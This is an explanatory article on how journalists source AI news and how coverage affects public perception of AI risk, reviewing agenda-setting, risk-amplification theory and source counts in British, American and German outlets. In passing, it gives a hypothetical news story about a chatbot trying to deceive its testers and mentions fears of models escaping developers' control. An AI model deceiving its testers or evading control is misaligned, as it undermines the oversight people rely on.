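# How journalists source AI news, and how the coverage affects public perception of AI risk

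## How sources, news agendas and risk perception are connected

Research on journalism about artificial intelligence (AI) asks where reporters get their information, which AI risks reach the public as a result, and whether the coverage changes what people fear. It draws on two older fields, both of which took up AI late. Communication scholars have studied since the late 1960s how the news shapes the public's sense of what matters. Over roughly the same period, risk researchers have tried to explain why people worry a great deal about some hazards that experts rate as minor and very little about others that kill thousands. According to *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), Fast and Horvitz analysed thirty years of coverage in *The New York Times* and found that interest in AI rose after 2009. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) reports that they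 also found growing concern about losing control of AI, alongside hope for its use in healthcare.

A source is any person, organisation or document that a reporter takes information from, whether or not the article quotes it. Sources for AI news include the AI labs (the companies that develop the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), university researchers, government bodies, insiders who leak, social media posts and other reporters' work.

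### The four links

News sources can affect how readers perceive AI risk through a four-step process. A source offers material, such as a press office's announcement of a new model, a researcher's paper or a memo leaked by an employee. A newsroom selects some of this material to cover, other newsrooms follow, and readers may then adjust their views. The process can fail at any step. For example, newsrooms may ignore a lab's announcements, or a story may run in every national paper without changing how worried readers are.

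Each link needs its own kind of evidence. To show that a source shaped a story, a researcher has to trace a claim or phrase from the article back to the release, briefing or grant behind it. Counting the people quoted in articles, for instance to measure industry's share, is easier but misses anyone who supplied a story without appearing in it. How reporters select stories is harder to observe because the material they reject is never published. Researchers have to interview reporters about what they received, or send them pitches that differ in a single respect. Publication dates can help show whether newsrooms follow each other, but they are not enough when two outlets react to the same event. The cleanest test of the effect on readers is an experiment that randomly assigns people to read either the risk story or something else. Repeated surveys can then show whether such an effect is large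 and lasting enough to matter outside the laboratory.

### Agenda-setting and the Chapel Hill study

Agenda-setting is the effect by which heavy news coverage of an issue makes it seem more important to the public. Montgomery College's textbook chapter *Agenda Setting Theory* traces the idea, though not the term, to Walter Lippmann's 1922 book *Public Opinion*. Lippmann argued that the mass media are the main connection between events in the world and the images of them in people's minds.

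Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw named the effect in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), a study of the 1968 US presidential campaign. They interviewed 100 registered voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, and chose only undecided voters because they expected them to be the most open to campaign news. Each voter named the two or three main things the government should do something about, regardless of what politicians were saying. McCombs and Shaw sorted and counted these answers to determine the voters' agenda.

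McCombs and Shaw measured the media agenda by content analysis, sorting articles or statements into defined categories and counting them. They covered nine outlets that carried most of the political news reaching the town: four local and regional newspapers, *The New York Times*, *Time*, *Newsweek*, and the evening news on NBC and CBS. They separated major items from minor ones by length and position. Foreign policy, law and order, fiscal policy, public welfare and civil rights dominated the coverage. The emphasis on these issues correlated with the voters' emphasis at +0.967 for major items and +0.979 for minor ones, where +1 would be a perfect match.

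A correlation that high does not show who influenced whom. The news may have taught voters which issues mattered, editors may have covered what they sensed voters already cared about, or both may have been reacting to the same war and riots. McCombs and Shaw granted that their correlations proved nothing by themselves, but they thought the rival explanations were weaker. Voters had hardly any way of following national politics except through the media, so their reaction to events would still have depended on the news. Earlier research had also found that editors' judgement of news differed sharply from their audiences' tastes, so pandering was unlikely to produce a near-perfect match. These are decent arguments, though the first depends on people lacking other access to the subject. The study also covered only one town and five issues, and because it compared voters as a group with the media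 as a group, it could not show that a given voter took up the issues of the paper she read.

McCombs reports in *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media* that most later comparisons found correlations of +0.5 or better, well below the Chapel Hill result but still substantial. He also describes a 1976 study in which researchers interviewed voters nine times, making it possible to see whether the media or public agenda changed first. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) judged the accumulated evidence mixed but mostly positive, and strongest for issues that people do not experience directly. McCombs and Shaw founded the theory, so an independent test would carry more weight.

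For *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas*, King, Schneer and White (2017) recruited 48 mostly small American outlets and had groups of them publish articles on agreed subjects on randomly chosen dates. Because the dates were random, neither public demand nor outside events could account for a systematic difference in discussion. Over the week, Twitter discussion in each broad policy area rose by 13,166 posts, or about 62.7% of a normal day's volume. That is roughly 9% more per day, a large effect for so little journalism. The Harvard Gazette reported that only three outlets were needed to produce it, and that the balance of opinion could shift by several percentage points. The topics included jobs, the environment and immigration. A Twitter post is a sign of attention, but it doesn't necessarily mean that its writer has changed their mind.

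Applied to AI, agenda-setting would influence which risks people think of at all. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) compared coverage in six countries and found that outlets ranked the risks differently. In the United States, right-leaning outlets gave most prominence to malicious use of AI, and left-leaning outlets to its social, economic and environmental harms. If agenda-setting works here as it did in Chapel Hill, the two readerships should name different risks when asked about AI. The study did not test this prediction, because it examined only news coverage.

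### Subsidies, followers and frames

An information subsidy is ready-made material, such as a press release or a briefing, that makes a story cheaper to produce. The communication scholar Oscar Gandy introduced the term in 1982. A reporter with two hours is more likely to write a story if somebody else has done the groundwork. The University of Zurich, for example, publicised an experiment by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi on narratives about existential risk (the risk that AI causes human extinction or an irreversible collapse of humanity's prospects) by issuing *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* (2025) through AlphaGalileo, a service that distributes research news to journalists. The release supplied a headline, a full citation, and each researcher's email address and telephone number. An AI lab does the same on a larger scale when it launches a model with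 charts, quotable executives and a briefing under embargo. Subsidised text is common enough online to complicate research on news coverage. Allaham and colleagues first had to filter their collection against a list of recognised news sites to exclude aggregators and distributors of press releases, which reduced it from 921,057 links to 178,172.

Intermedia agenda-setting is the effect of one medium's choice of issues on another's. Suppose a researcher posts on X about a chatbot that tried to deceive its testers, a technology site writes up the post, and a national newspaper then assigns a reporter because the subject is "everywhere". The newspaper then runs a story its editors might never have chosen from their own reporting. Studies of X and newsrooms have to work out how often this happens, but evidence from other subjects suggests that no medium always leads. *Agendamelding and COVID-19*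 (2023) compared a sample of 6 million tweets with newspaper and television coverage from the first half of 2020, and found that traditional media led in describing the virus for 13 weeks, then social media led for the final five. An outlet may also pass over a risk story because a competitor had it first, as Bryce, Dowling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Media amplification under the floodlight*.

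Agenda-setting concerns whether AI is in the news, while framing concerns how the coverage presents it and which aspects stand out. *Method, Mind, and Morality* cites four narratives that Gilardi and colleagues proposed for news about AI: existential risk, accelerationism (roughly, the view that development should go as fast as possible), immediate harms to society, and a balance of risks. A reporter could accurately cover the same model launch using any of the four.

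The scope of a story can also frame its subject. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI as We Describe It*, examined 21,773 items about large language models in health, drawn from news, research press releases, YouTube, TikTok and Reddit. Most were positive and episodic (about an isolated case rather than the wider system). When risks came up, they were usually presented as a problem of wrong information, with little explanation of why systems that generate text make errors. A reader could learn that a chatbot once gave bad medical advice but have no idea whether to expect it again.

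Scholars have applied the word "framing" to problem definitions, moral judgements, recurring themes and single phrases. *Agendamelding and COVID-19* quotes the complaint that many framing studies have only the term in common. Two studies that both report a "risk frame" in AI news may therefore have counted different things.

### Attention and fear

Salience is how readily an issue comes to mind or how important it seems. Risk perception is people's judgement of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. A survey that asks for the most important problem facing the country measures salience, while one that asks respondents for the chance that AI will take their job measures part of risk perception. The two can change separately. Months of stories about AI and employment may make the subject more salient while readers' estimates of the danger stay the same, or fall if the stories are reassuring.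 Agenda-setting studies, including the Chapel Hill study, measure salience.

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* treats the likelihood of a development in AI, its risk and its usefulness as separate judgements, among both experts and the public. Someone can think an outcome is likely but harmless, or unlikely but terrible. Technical risk analysis multiplies probability by magnitude, so a one-in-ten chance of ten deaths equals a one-in-a-thousand chance of a thousand deaths, as each gives one expected death. Most people do not treat the two alike, because they also care whether they chose the risk, whether they can do anything about it, how familiar it is and whether it could end in catastrophe. AI's more speculative dangers raise nearly all of these concerns, so public alarm that exceeds an expert's estimate does not by itself show that the news misled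 anyone.

### The social amplification of risk

The best-known attempt to link news coverage to risk perception is the framework proposed in *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) after the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. The framework draws on communications theory, in which a signal travels from a sender through relays to a receiver. Each relay strengthens some parts of the signal, weakens others and in effect sends on a new message. For a risk, the relays, or "amplification stations", include the scientist who assesses it, the agency that manages it, the news media, activist groups, opinion leaders, and friends and colleagues. The framework also covers the weakening of risk signals, and the paper gives indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt as examples of hazards that drew too little public interest.

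Amplification happens in two stages. In the stage when information is flowing, four of its features matter: its volume, how far people dispute it, how dramatic it is, and what symbols it carries. Volume can raise concern whatever the content, because repeated stories keep attention on one danger and crowd out others. Disputes between experts tend to increase doubt about whether anyone understands the hazard, which is relevant to AI because researchers disagree in public about the risk of extinction.

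In the second stage, people and institutions interpret what they have heard. Kasperson and colleagues emphasize an event's "signal value", meaning what it seems to foretell. A train wreck that kills many people may cause little lasting disturbance because people understand trains, while a small accident in an unfamiliar system can suggest that worse is coming. Kasperson and colleagues' examples of events with high signal value include the resignation of regulators or company officials on grounds of conscience, which the public may read as evidence that managers are concealing the risk. A researcher who quits an AI lab with a public warning closely fits that description.

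The reactions then have wider consequences. Kasperson and colleagues estimated that the Three Mile Island accident probably killed nobody, yet it devastated the utility that owned the plant and led to stricter regulation of the whole nuclear industry and stronger public opposition to it.

Neri and Cozman (2020), in *The role of experts in the public perception of risk of artificial intelligence*, applied the framework to tweets about AI from 2007 to 2018. They found that the image of AI as a risk was mostly one of existential risk, that it became popular after the fourth quarter of 2014, and that it originated in experts' public statements. The framework was built around accidents, but no disaster triggered this image of AI, so reporters' choice of experts seems more important here than it would be for, say, chemical spills. However, Twitter users are not representative of the public, and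 a study of tweets cannot separate the effect of what experts said from the effect of how the news covered it.

Critics usually say that the framework describes better than it predicts. In 1988 its creators left open whether it would ever forecast public reactions. Kasperson, Webler and colleagues (2022), in *The social amplification of risk framework*, called it "a conceptual framework and not a theory" and observed that researchers had put more effort into measuring coverage than into clarifying how coverage changes perceptions. Zinn and Taylor-Gooby, in *Risk as an Interdisciplinary Research Area*, say it has "weak predictive ability". This is partly because scholars lack clear criteria for deciding whether amplification has occurred, a complaint that Bryce and colleagues repeat. Almost any outcome therefore fits the framework, since a rise in public worry after heavy coverage counts as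 amplification, and the absence of a rise can be explained by another station weakening the signal.

A report for Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE, 2001), raised a different objection to the framework. It found that people combine the news with personal experience and other knowledge, and concluded that the framework was useful for raising questions but could not fully explain the media's impact.

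Still, risk perception does follow coverage in some cases, as the framework suggests. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* describes research by Frewer, Miles and Marsh on genetically modified food, in which perceived risk rose as coverage of the risks increased and fell as it declined. Perceived benefits also fell but stayed low for at least a year after the initial reports, so a researcher who asked only about risk would have missed this lasting effect.

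### How much room the news has in the case of AI

AI coverage is likely to have more influence than most coverage because the subject is technical and much of the important work happens inside companies. Readers have no independent way to check whether a new model is dangerous or whether its maker's reported tests were any good. Weaver and colleagues found agenda-setting strongest in this situation, and McCombs and Shaw's argument about voters who have no other way to learn about events also holds best here. Reporters have similar trouble checking claims, which gives anyone with inside knowledge some power over the story.

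However, more than a billion people now use AI systems themselves. Unlike with nuclear power, they can form a view of the technology by trying it, for example by asking a chatbot a question and catching a mistake. Zhou and colleagues expect this experience to change how much public discourse shapes perceptions, but they do not say in which direction. In older work, Kasperson and colleagues held that direct experience can either increase or reduce a sense of risk. People with direct experience also do not always rely on it. In the pandemic study, Twitter users drew on their personal experience of COVID-19 far less than the statistical models predicted, and relied on traditional and social media instead.

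How much news coverage affects people's perception of AI risk probably depends on the risk. Using AI daily teaches people something about wrong answers, and perhaps about the risk to their own jobs, but very little about whether a model could help somebody build a biological weapon or escape its developers' control. For those risks, people have far less besides the news on which to base their views.

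## Who gets quoted in AI coverage

Readers who cannot check a claim about AI depend on the people the reporter asked. Several research teams have counted the people quoted or mentioned in sets of AI articles and calculated source shares, the percentage of those people who belong to a given group, such as industry. Published source shares for industry range from 30% to 67%, and different counting methods may explain part of that range.

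These studies examine AI coverage itself, and they bear only on the link between source and story.

### Britain and *The New York Times*

In the best-known count, *An Industry-Led Debate*, Brennen, Howard and Nielsen (2018) analysed eight months of reporting on AI in six mainstream British news outlets. An industry product, announcement or initiative prompted nearly 60% of the articles. The Oxford Internet Institute's press release, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018), lists smartphones, running shoes, sex robots and brain preservation among the subjects, and reports that 12% of articles mentioned Elon Musk.

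Industry supplied 33% of the unique sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers. Academics made up about 17%, and the Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* repeats that figure. Government made up 5 to 6%. Together, the three groups account for a little over half of the sources.

The claim in the title therefore depends more on the 60% figure than on the 33% figure. Suppose a company launches a diagnostic tool and a reporter interviews its chief executive and three sceptical doctors. Only one of the four sources is from industry, but the company still chose the subject and the day. The 60% figure also has a weakness, because it includes investigations into faulty industry products.

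*Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) found a much higher share of industry sources in *The New York Times* from January to March 2024. Of the people quoted in the newspaper's AI articles, 67% worked in the commercial technology industry, as did 61% of the people mentioned. People from civil society organisations made up 3.5% of those mentioned and, according to Barakat's *Selective Perspectives*, 6% of those quoted. The newspaper covered Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, more often than any other individuals.

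In a close reading of the quotations, Barakat also found that several articles called people from technology companies "AI experts", while another introduced a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, as an "outside expert". Articles tended to present people from outside the industry as sceptics, whatever they had said. Barakat does not say how often this pattern occurred.

The Maybe, the firm that published the count, campaigns on technology and power, so the result suits its cause, though that does not make the figures wrong. A bigger problem is that *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* does not state how many articles or people its percentages are based on, so 67% could mean 40 people out of 60 or 400 out of 600.

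The sample also covers only three months, so a few running stories can make up much of it. One of the articles reported that a court had dismissed a lawsuit by X, Musk's social media company, against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a group that had studied antisemitic posts on the platform. A story like that features company people whatever the reporter's sourcing habits. Barakat expects the findings to hold for mainstream outlets in general, but a sample from one newspaper cannot establish that.

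### Experts in the German press

The most detailed study, *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?* by Lüders, Promies and colleagues, tests the complaint that journalists favour business. It covers 905 articles about text-generating AI that ten German newspapers and magazines published between 1 November 2022 and 1 April 2024. The publications ranged from the tabloid *BILD* and the weekly *Der Spiegel* to regional papers such as the *Stuttgarter Zeitung*. The study excluded articles that dealt only with robots, medical AI or image generators.

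Software found 10,422 names in 851 articles. The researchers then removed companies, AI models and anyone the articles did not quote directly or indirectly, and classified the remaining people by hand. They ended up with 1,247 "actors" in 689 articles who had commented on large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots.

Business accounted for 375 (30.07%) and science for 372 (29.83%), followed by politics (11.95%), education (5.77%) and culture (5.53%).

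The 1,247 are appearances, so someone who appears in several articles is counted several times. Musk has the most, with 33, followed by Altman with 32. Most people appeared in only one article. The 145 who appeared in more than one made up 17% of all individuals, which implies that the newspapers quoted roughly 850 different people.

Lüders and colleagues then asked what kind of knowledge each person could offer, because an employer's name says little about that. They distinguish three main types of expertise:

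- **Performative expertise** is the skill of building AI systems, with or without the ability to explain how they work.
- **Epistemic expertise** is scientific knowledge of how the technology works, what effects it has and where it fails.
- **Moral expertise** is informed ethical judgement from people who have studied and discussed the technology closely without developing it.

An engineer at a chatbot company normally falls under the first heading, a computer scientist who measures the chatbot's error rate under the second, and a philosopher who argues about its use in schools under the third. Most politicians, and people who just use AI or are harmed by it, count as experts only in the loose sense that a reporter consulted them.

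About 59% of the appearances involved expertise in the stricter sense. The paper gives the number of these appearances as 730, although its percentages imply 735. Performative experts made up 41% of this group, moral experts 25% and epistemic experts 20%. The rest were other kinds of experts, such as specialised journalists or non-fiction authors.

About four in five of the performative experts came from AI or software companies. Of the 150 epistemic experts, 147 came from science. Half of the moral experts were scientists, but the newspapers also turned to the novelist John Grisham three times and to Ramona Pop of the German consumer organisation VZBV four times.

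Scientists tied with business representatives in how often they were quoted, but only 147 of their 372 appearances, about 40%, were as epistemic experts. That is 12% of all the people quoted. In their other appearances, they mostly discussed consequences and ethics, or spoke in some other role. Lüders and colleagues therefore reject the idea of an industry-led debate, but find a shortage of independent judgement on how the technology works. The shortage seems the more important finding for AI risk, because readers who want to know whether a model could do something dangerous need to hear from someone who understands the system and does not sell it.

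Business people made up about half of everyone quoted in August 2023, but between July and September 52.5% of the business people quoted spoke as users of AI or as people affected by it. The category includes both Altman and a manager who tries out ChatGPT in a marketing department. Performative experts from AI and software companies account for 241 appearances, or 19% of the total, which is probably a better estimate of how often readers heard from the people who make the technology.

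In the first months, users were quoted most often. In April 2023, just after an open letter had called for a pause in AI development, performative experts rose to 35% and moral experts to 18%, while users fell to 15%. Moral experts led again from July to September, and Lüders and colleagues know of no event that would explain this. Some of these changes may be noise, because few people were quoted each month (46 performative experts in April, for instance).

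### How far to trust the German categories

One coder classified all the German material over twelve days in June 2024, and a second classified part of it. The researchers measured the two coders' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Content analysts usually want at least 0.8. The variable for expert status scored below that, and Lüders and colleagues call conclusions from it tentative.

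The lowest agreement score, 0.64, was for the more basic decision of whether a person had said anything about language models at all, which determines who is counted. Lüders and colleagues reply that the check covered only 81 cases, most of which got the same answer, and that alpha can understate agreement under those conditions. They have a point, but the total of 1,247 is still less reliable than it looks.

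The coding rules also have a problem that a second coder would not catch. They count a person from a company that develops AI as an expert in AI development because of the employer. The paper's example is Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, who has compared AI with electricity and fire. The remark shows no technical skill, and the researchers say they would probably have coded it as "other" if it had come from somebody in the arts. The 41% for performative expertise is therefore partly another measure of where people work.

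None of this casts much doubt on the tie between business and science, because it is easier to establish who employs a person than to judge what they know. The split into 41%, 25% and 20% is less reliable.

### Why the counts disagree

The British and German studies draw opposite conclusions from similar industry shares, 33% and 30% respectively. The academic shares differ far more, at about 17% in Britain and 30% in Germany. The German results count against the view that business people do most of the talking. But because the team did not measure what prompted each article, the results don't show whether company announcements determine what newspapers cover.

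Even the similarity between 33% and 30% may be a coincidence, because the two teams counted different things. An invented example shows how much this can matter. In ten articles about AI, the chief executive of an AI lab appears in seven, an engineer from another company appears in one more, and the other two have no industry source. Eight people from outside industry, including professors, officials and a campaigner, appear once each across the ten.

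| What the researcher counts | Industry | Total | Industry share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different people | 2 | 10 | 20% |
| Appearances (each person once per article) | 8 | 16 | 50% |
| Articles with at least one industry source | 8 | 10 | 80% |

All three results are correct. Counting different people shows how wide a range of people reporters draw on. Counting appearances is better for estimating how often a reader encounters somebody from industry, since the same chief executive appearing seven times is seven encounters. The share of articles with an industry source shows how common such sources are, but it doesn't reflect how many other people each story quotes. Counting quotations or words would produce another figure if the chief executive talks at length.

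The share of sources is easy to confuse with the share of articles. Brennen and colleagues reported that 33% of unique sources came from industry, but the Oxford Internet Institute wrote in its press release that a third of *articles* were "based on industry sources". The true share of articles could be very different. In the invented example, 20% of the people correspond to 80% of the articles.

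Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, analysed 208 articles published in three US newspapers, *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*, between July 2021 and June 2022. Someone from a company appeared in 155 of the articles (75%), and an expert from outside the companies appeared in 134 (64%). Many articles cited both.

| Study | Coverage | What it counts | Business or technology industry | Academics or other experts |
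|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brennen and colleagues | Six UK outlets, eight months, published 2018 | Unique sources | 33% | About 17% |
| Vicsek and colleagues | Three US newspapers, July 2021 to June 2022 | Articles with at least one such source | 75% | 64% |
| Lüders and colleagues | Ten German titles, November 2022 to April 2024 | Appearances | 30% | 30% |
| Barakat | *The New York Times*, January to March 2024 | People quoted | 67% | Included in the other 33% |

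Barakat does not say whether a person who appears in twenty articles counts once or twenty times. Since Musk and Altman were the most frequent names, counting each appearance would raise the industry share. Counting quotes and counting mentions also give different results, as the gap between 67% and 61% shows. For example, a newspaper can mention Musk in a story about a lawsuit without interviewing him.

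The German study's business category also includes companies of every kind, while Barakat counted only the commercial technology industry. Because the narrower category has the larger share, the real contrast is wider than 30% against 67%. The American figure is more than three times the 19% for experts from AI and software companies in Germany.

Location probably explains some of this. *The New York Times* covers American technology companies as domestic businesses whose executives are within reach and whose lawsuits are in nearby courts. A regional paper in Stuttgart may find it much easier to reach a professor at the local university than anyone at OpenAI. This explanation is a guess, since no study has applied the same counting method to coverage from the same weeks in both countries.

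The British count and the year of coverage from the three American newspapers both ended before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compared the six months before the launch with the six months after it, using 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites. The volume of coverage rose tenfold, and experts and political leaders became more central to it. The study analysed the structure of sentences about AI and does not report what share of sources each group made up, but it suggests that a count from 2018 is a poor guide to 2023.

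The choice of outlets may also affect who a study finds quoted. Ryazanov and colleagues left out newspapers behind paywalls, including *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*, because collecting their articles was technically difficult and raised legal and ethical problems. Lüders and colleagues used print titles and found that politicians made up only 12% of appearances, which surprised them because politicians feature much more in news about climate change and COVID-19. The two studies differ in country, outlet and method, so it is hard to say which accounts for the contrast in their results.

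The American counts use different units, but all show that campaigners and civil society groups rarely appear. In Barakat's sample, they made up 6% of the people quoted and 3.5% of those mentioned. In the older sample, activists appeared in 8 of the 208 articles. This agreement makes the finding more reliable than any single figure for industry.

### Sources and the tone of the story

Who gets quoted matters mostly if it changes how an article portrays AI. Vicsek and colleagues compared the sources in each article with whether the article emphasized AI's benefits or its costs. Three graduate students classified the emphasis, and their agreement was generally above 0.8. Benefits prevailed in 46% of all articles and costs in 37%.

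The gap was far wider when the researchers compared articles by whether the people cited had a stake in the AI product under discussion. Benefits prevailed in 71% of articles that cited only people with a stake, 46% of those that also cited other sources, and 12% of those that cited only people without a stake or cited nobody. Articles that cited government sources or activists tended to be critical, and costs prevailed in seven of the eight that cited an activist.

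This does not show that the sources caused the tone. Reporters covering a promising new tool will quote its makers, and their stories will probably be favourable anyway, while reporters covering a biased algorithm will turn to critics. *The Wall Street Journal* was also the most positive of the three newspapers and supplied 100 of the 208 articles, so its habits strongly affect the overall percentages. To isolate the effect of the sources, a researcher would need stories on the same subject that differ only in whom they quote.

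In the study by Vicsek and colleagues, articles that cited experts from outside the companies were also more often positive than negative, by 43% to 34%. The researchers explain that these experts were often describing systems they were developing themselves. A university researcher seeking funding for a project has an interest in its success, much as a company does. The British and German figures for academic sources are therefore an upper limit on the share of independent experts, which may be much lower.

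Industry sources also don't guarantee friendly coverage. Of the articles that cited only people with a stake in the product, 21% emphasized costs over benefits because the journalists had added their own criticism. The share was 38% in *The New York Times* and 7% in *The Wall Street Journal*. Overall, articles in *The New York Times* stressed costs slightly more often than benefits. These articles are from 2021 and 2022, well before Barakat's sample, but they suggest that when 67% of quotations come from industry, it doesn't follow that 67% of the coverage reflects industry opinion.

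### The reporters behind the counts

Counts of who gets quoted also depend on the habits of the reporters, and a small group can write much of the coverage of AI. Nguyen and Hekman (2022), in *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, collected 3,098 articles that *The New York Times*, *The Guardian*, *Wired* and *Gizmodo* published between January 2010 and May 2021. The 1,098 authors averaged fewer than three articles each, but a handful, whom Nguyen and Hekman call "A.I. alpha journalists", wrote a disproportionate number.

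Cade Metz wrote close to 200 of the 1,148 articles in the sample from *Wired* and *The New York Times*, or about one in six. Tom Simonite at *Wired* and George Dvorsky at *Gizmodo* were also prolific. *The Guardian* spread the work more evenly, and only a few of its writers, such as Alex Hern and Ian Sample, wrote more than 20 articles each.

Writers moved between the American outlets, but only a handful published both there and in *The Guardian*. Nguyen and Hekman interpret this as a sign that journalists take their expertise with them when they change newsrooms. If so, they may also take their contacts, and two outlets that seem to have chosen the same sources independently may have got them from one reporter. Nguyen and Hekman did not record whom the journalists quoted, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

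Because of this concentration, studies like those above may draw much of their material from two or three people when they sample a few months of one newspaper. If one of those people changes jobs or starts a long investigation, the industry share could move by several points with no change in editorial policy.

Nguyen and Hekman found that the 1,098 authors included people from technology, academia and government as well as reporters. A company executive who writes an opinion piece has more control over the text than one who gives an interview, but a count of quoted people can leave out the executive who wrote the piece.

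### The wider literature and the years since 2024

In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen describes a review by Saba Rebecca Brause and co-authors of 30 published studies. Most of the studies found a steep rise in the volume of coverage, along with "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". Nielsen also cites a Canadian team's finding that AI was covered more as business news than as science news, with very few critical voices in the established media. He concludes that industry sources tend to lead the coverage, though he co-wrote the British study and so is not a neutral judge of this.

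Despite its size, the review supports the industry-led view only indirectly, because it summarises tone and subject matter, and an article's economic angle does not show who was quoted. Lüders and colleagues make a similar point about why their findings differ from earlier work, most of which analysed topics rather than people. One exception, a 2021 study of Austrian media by Brantner and Saurwein, came closer to their result.

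The thirty studies are also not fully independent of one another. Ryazanov and colleagues point out that *The New York Times* is the main source of data in several of the most comprehensive ones, that nearly all of them cover American or British media, and that most predate ChatGPT. When many studies use the same newspaper, its peculiarities can be mistaken for general patterns.

The evidence is also getting old. The German sample is the most recent of the counts, and it ends on 1 April 2024. *Disappointment or hype?* came out in January 2026, when its newest articles were already about three and a half years old. A search in December 2026 found no count of sources in AI coverage from 2025 or 2026, although one may exist.

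*The Many Morals of AI* (2026) finds that North American stories about AI stress cautionary values more than stories from elsewhere do, and that much of the difference disappears after accounting for the generally more negative tone of North American news. This fits poorly with the older picture of cheerful, industry-led coverage, but it does not show whether reporters have changed their sources or are writing more sceptically about the same ones.

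Counting who gets quoted may soon become easier. *Toward AI-Powered Source Audits*, published in *Columbia Journalism Review*, describes a test of seven generative AI models on extracting quotations from articles by *The New York Times* and the Associated Press. The models did surprisingly well, and the research team is building a tool to help newsrooms notice when they rely too heavily on one type of source. Such software could process years of coverage with a single method, which would remove many of the mismatches between existing studies. People would still have to decide how to classify ambiguous sources, such as a professor who has founded an AI company and could be counted under either science or business.

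## Which AI researchers become news sources

Academics made up about 17% of the sources in the British count and 30% of the people quoted in the German one. Neither figure shows which academics reporters choose out of the thousands who work on AI. The best evidence on that is a 2019 Reuters Institute factsheet by Scott Brennen and three colleagues. It deals specifically with AI coverage but, like the two counts, covers only the link between source and story.

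The team started with scholars instead of articles. They searched Google Scholar for people with academic email addresses who listed AI, machine learning, deep learning or neural networks as a speciality, and took the 150 most cited in the UK and the 150 most cited in the US. They then searched for each name, together with AI keywords, in a database of 34 British and 80 American news outlets covering 5 September 1980 to 14 September 2019. This approach shows which scholars never appear in the news, which a count of quoted people cannot do, but it counts all mentions, not only interviews.

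### Ten names in each country

The ten most mentioned scholars received 76.9% of all mentions in the UK and 70% in the US. In 39 years, 61.7% of the British scholars and 56% of the American ones were not mentioned once, yet these scholars accounted for more than half of the academic citations in both countries.

Being highly cited did little to get AI researchers into the news. The ten most cited scholars in the UK had 27.4% of the citations but 7.5% of the news mentions. In the US, the ten most cited had 20.2% of the citations and 3.6% of the mentions. Across both countries, only 12 people had more than 30 mentions each, and together they received 64.1% of all mentions. Nine of the 12 had strong ties to industry, and two were philosophers.

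To separate the possible causes, the researchers used a negative binomial regression. This method estimated how a scholar's number of news mentions changed with citations, academic field, length of career, gender or industry ties while the other characteristics stayed the same. It suits data in which most people have a count of zero and a few have very high counts.

The model showed no statistically significant relation between citations and mentions, but everyone in the sample was already among the most cited scholars in the country. The result shows that reporters do not distinguish between the 5th and the 105th most cited scholar, but leaves open whether they would call an uncited one as readily.

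Later work has sometimes misreported these findings. Ryazanov and colleagues write that the ten most *cited* scholars take up 70% of the media space, but the figure is for the ten most *mentioned*. This error makes the press appear to follow academic reputation, when the data suggest otherwise.

The percentages are shares of the mentions that went to 150 selected academics, so they do not mean that ten people supplied 70% of the expert comment on AI. When Lüders and colleagues counted everybody quoted, the top two names, Musk and Altman, made up only about 5% of appearances. The Reuters Institute sample also left out people at companies who had no academic affiliation, as well as critics of AI who publish little research. The sample ends more than three years before ChatGPT's release, and nobody seems to have repeated the study.

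### How much industry ties matter

Most of the coverage of the 300 academics went to the few who also worked for companies. The shares below come from the factsheet, and the ratios in the fourth row are calculated from them.

| | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| Scholars with industry ties | 20 of 150 | 29 of 150 |
| Their share of citations | 15% | 19.3% |
| Their share of news mentions | 56.6% | 71.9% |
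| Mentions per head compared with other scholars | 8.5 times | 10.7 times |
| The same comparison in the regression model | 34.6 times | 20.6 times |

In the UK, 20 people received 56.6% of mentions, an average of 2.83% each. The other 130 people received the remaining 43.4%, an average of 0.33% each, so people in the first group were mentioned 8.5 times as often on average. In the US, the averages were 2.48% and 0.23%, a ratio of 10.7.

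Academic standing explains very little of this gap. The American scholars with industry ties made up 19.3% of the sample and received 19.3% of the citations, while their British counterparts made up 13.3% and received 15%. Other academics therefore cited the two groups at about the same rate, but the press mentioned one roughly ten times as often as the other.

The model's ratios are larger because it adjusts for the other four characteristics. With industry ties as the only characteristic, it would produce the ratios of 8.5 and 10.7. Suppose one philosopher with no company ties has 200 mentions. In the simple calculation, she raises the average for all 130 scholars without ties. The model can attribute much of her coverage to her field instead. This lowers the predicted number of mentions for an ordinary computer scientist without ties, which increases the estimated advantage of a computer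 scientist with ties.

A few famous people can change such an estimate greatly, and the researchers warn that theirs contains "a large degree of uncertainty". The simple ratio is higher in the US, but the modelled one is higher in the UK. It seems safe to say that scholars with industry ties got many times more coverage, but not that the true figure is 34.6.

It is also unclear whether working in industry makes researchers well known or companies hire researchers who already are. A company can promote its researchers through a press office that few universities could match, and its products give reporters a reason to call. But technology companies were also hiring prominent academics, sometimes in joint posts that let them keep their university jobs. One British journalist complained to the team that "every academic in the field ends up working at DeepMind".

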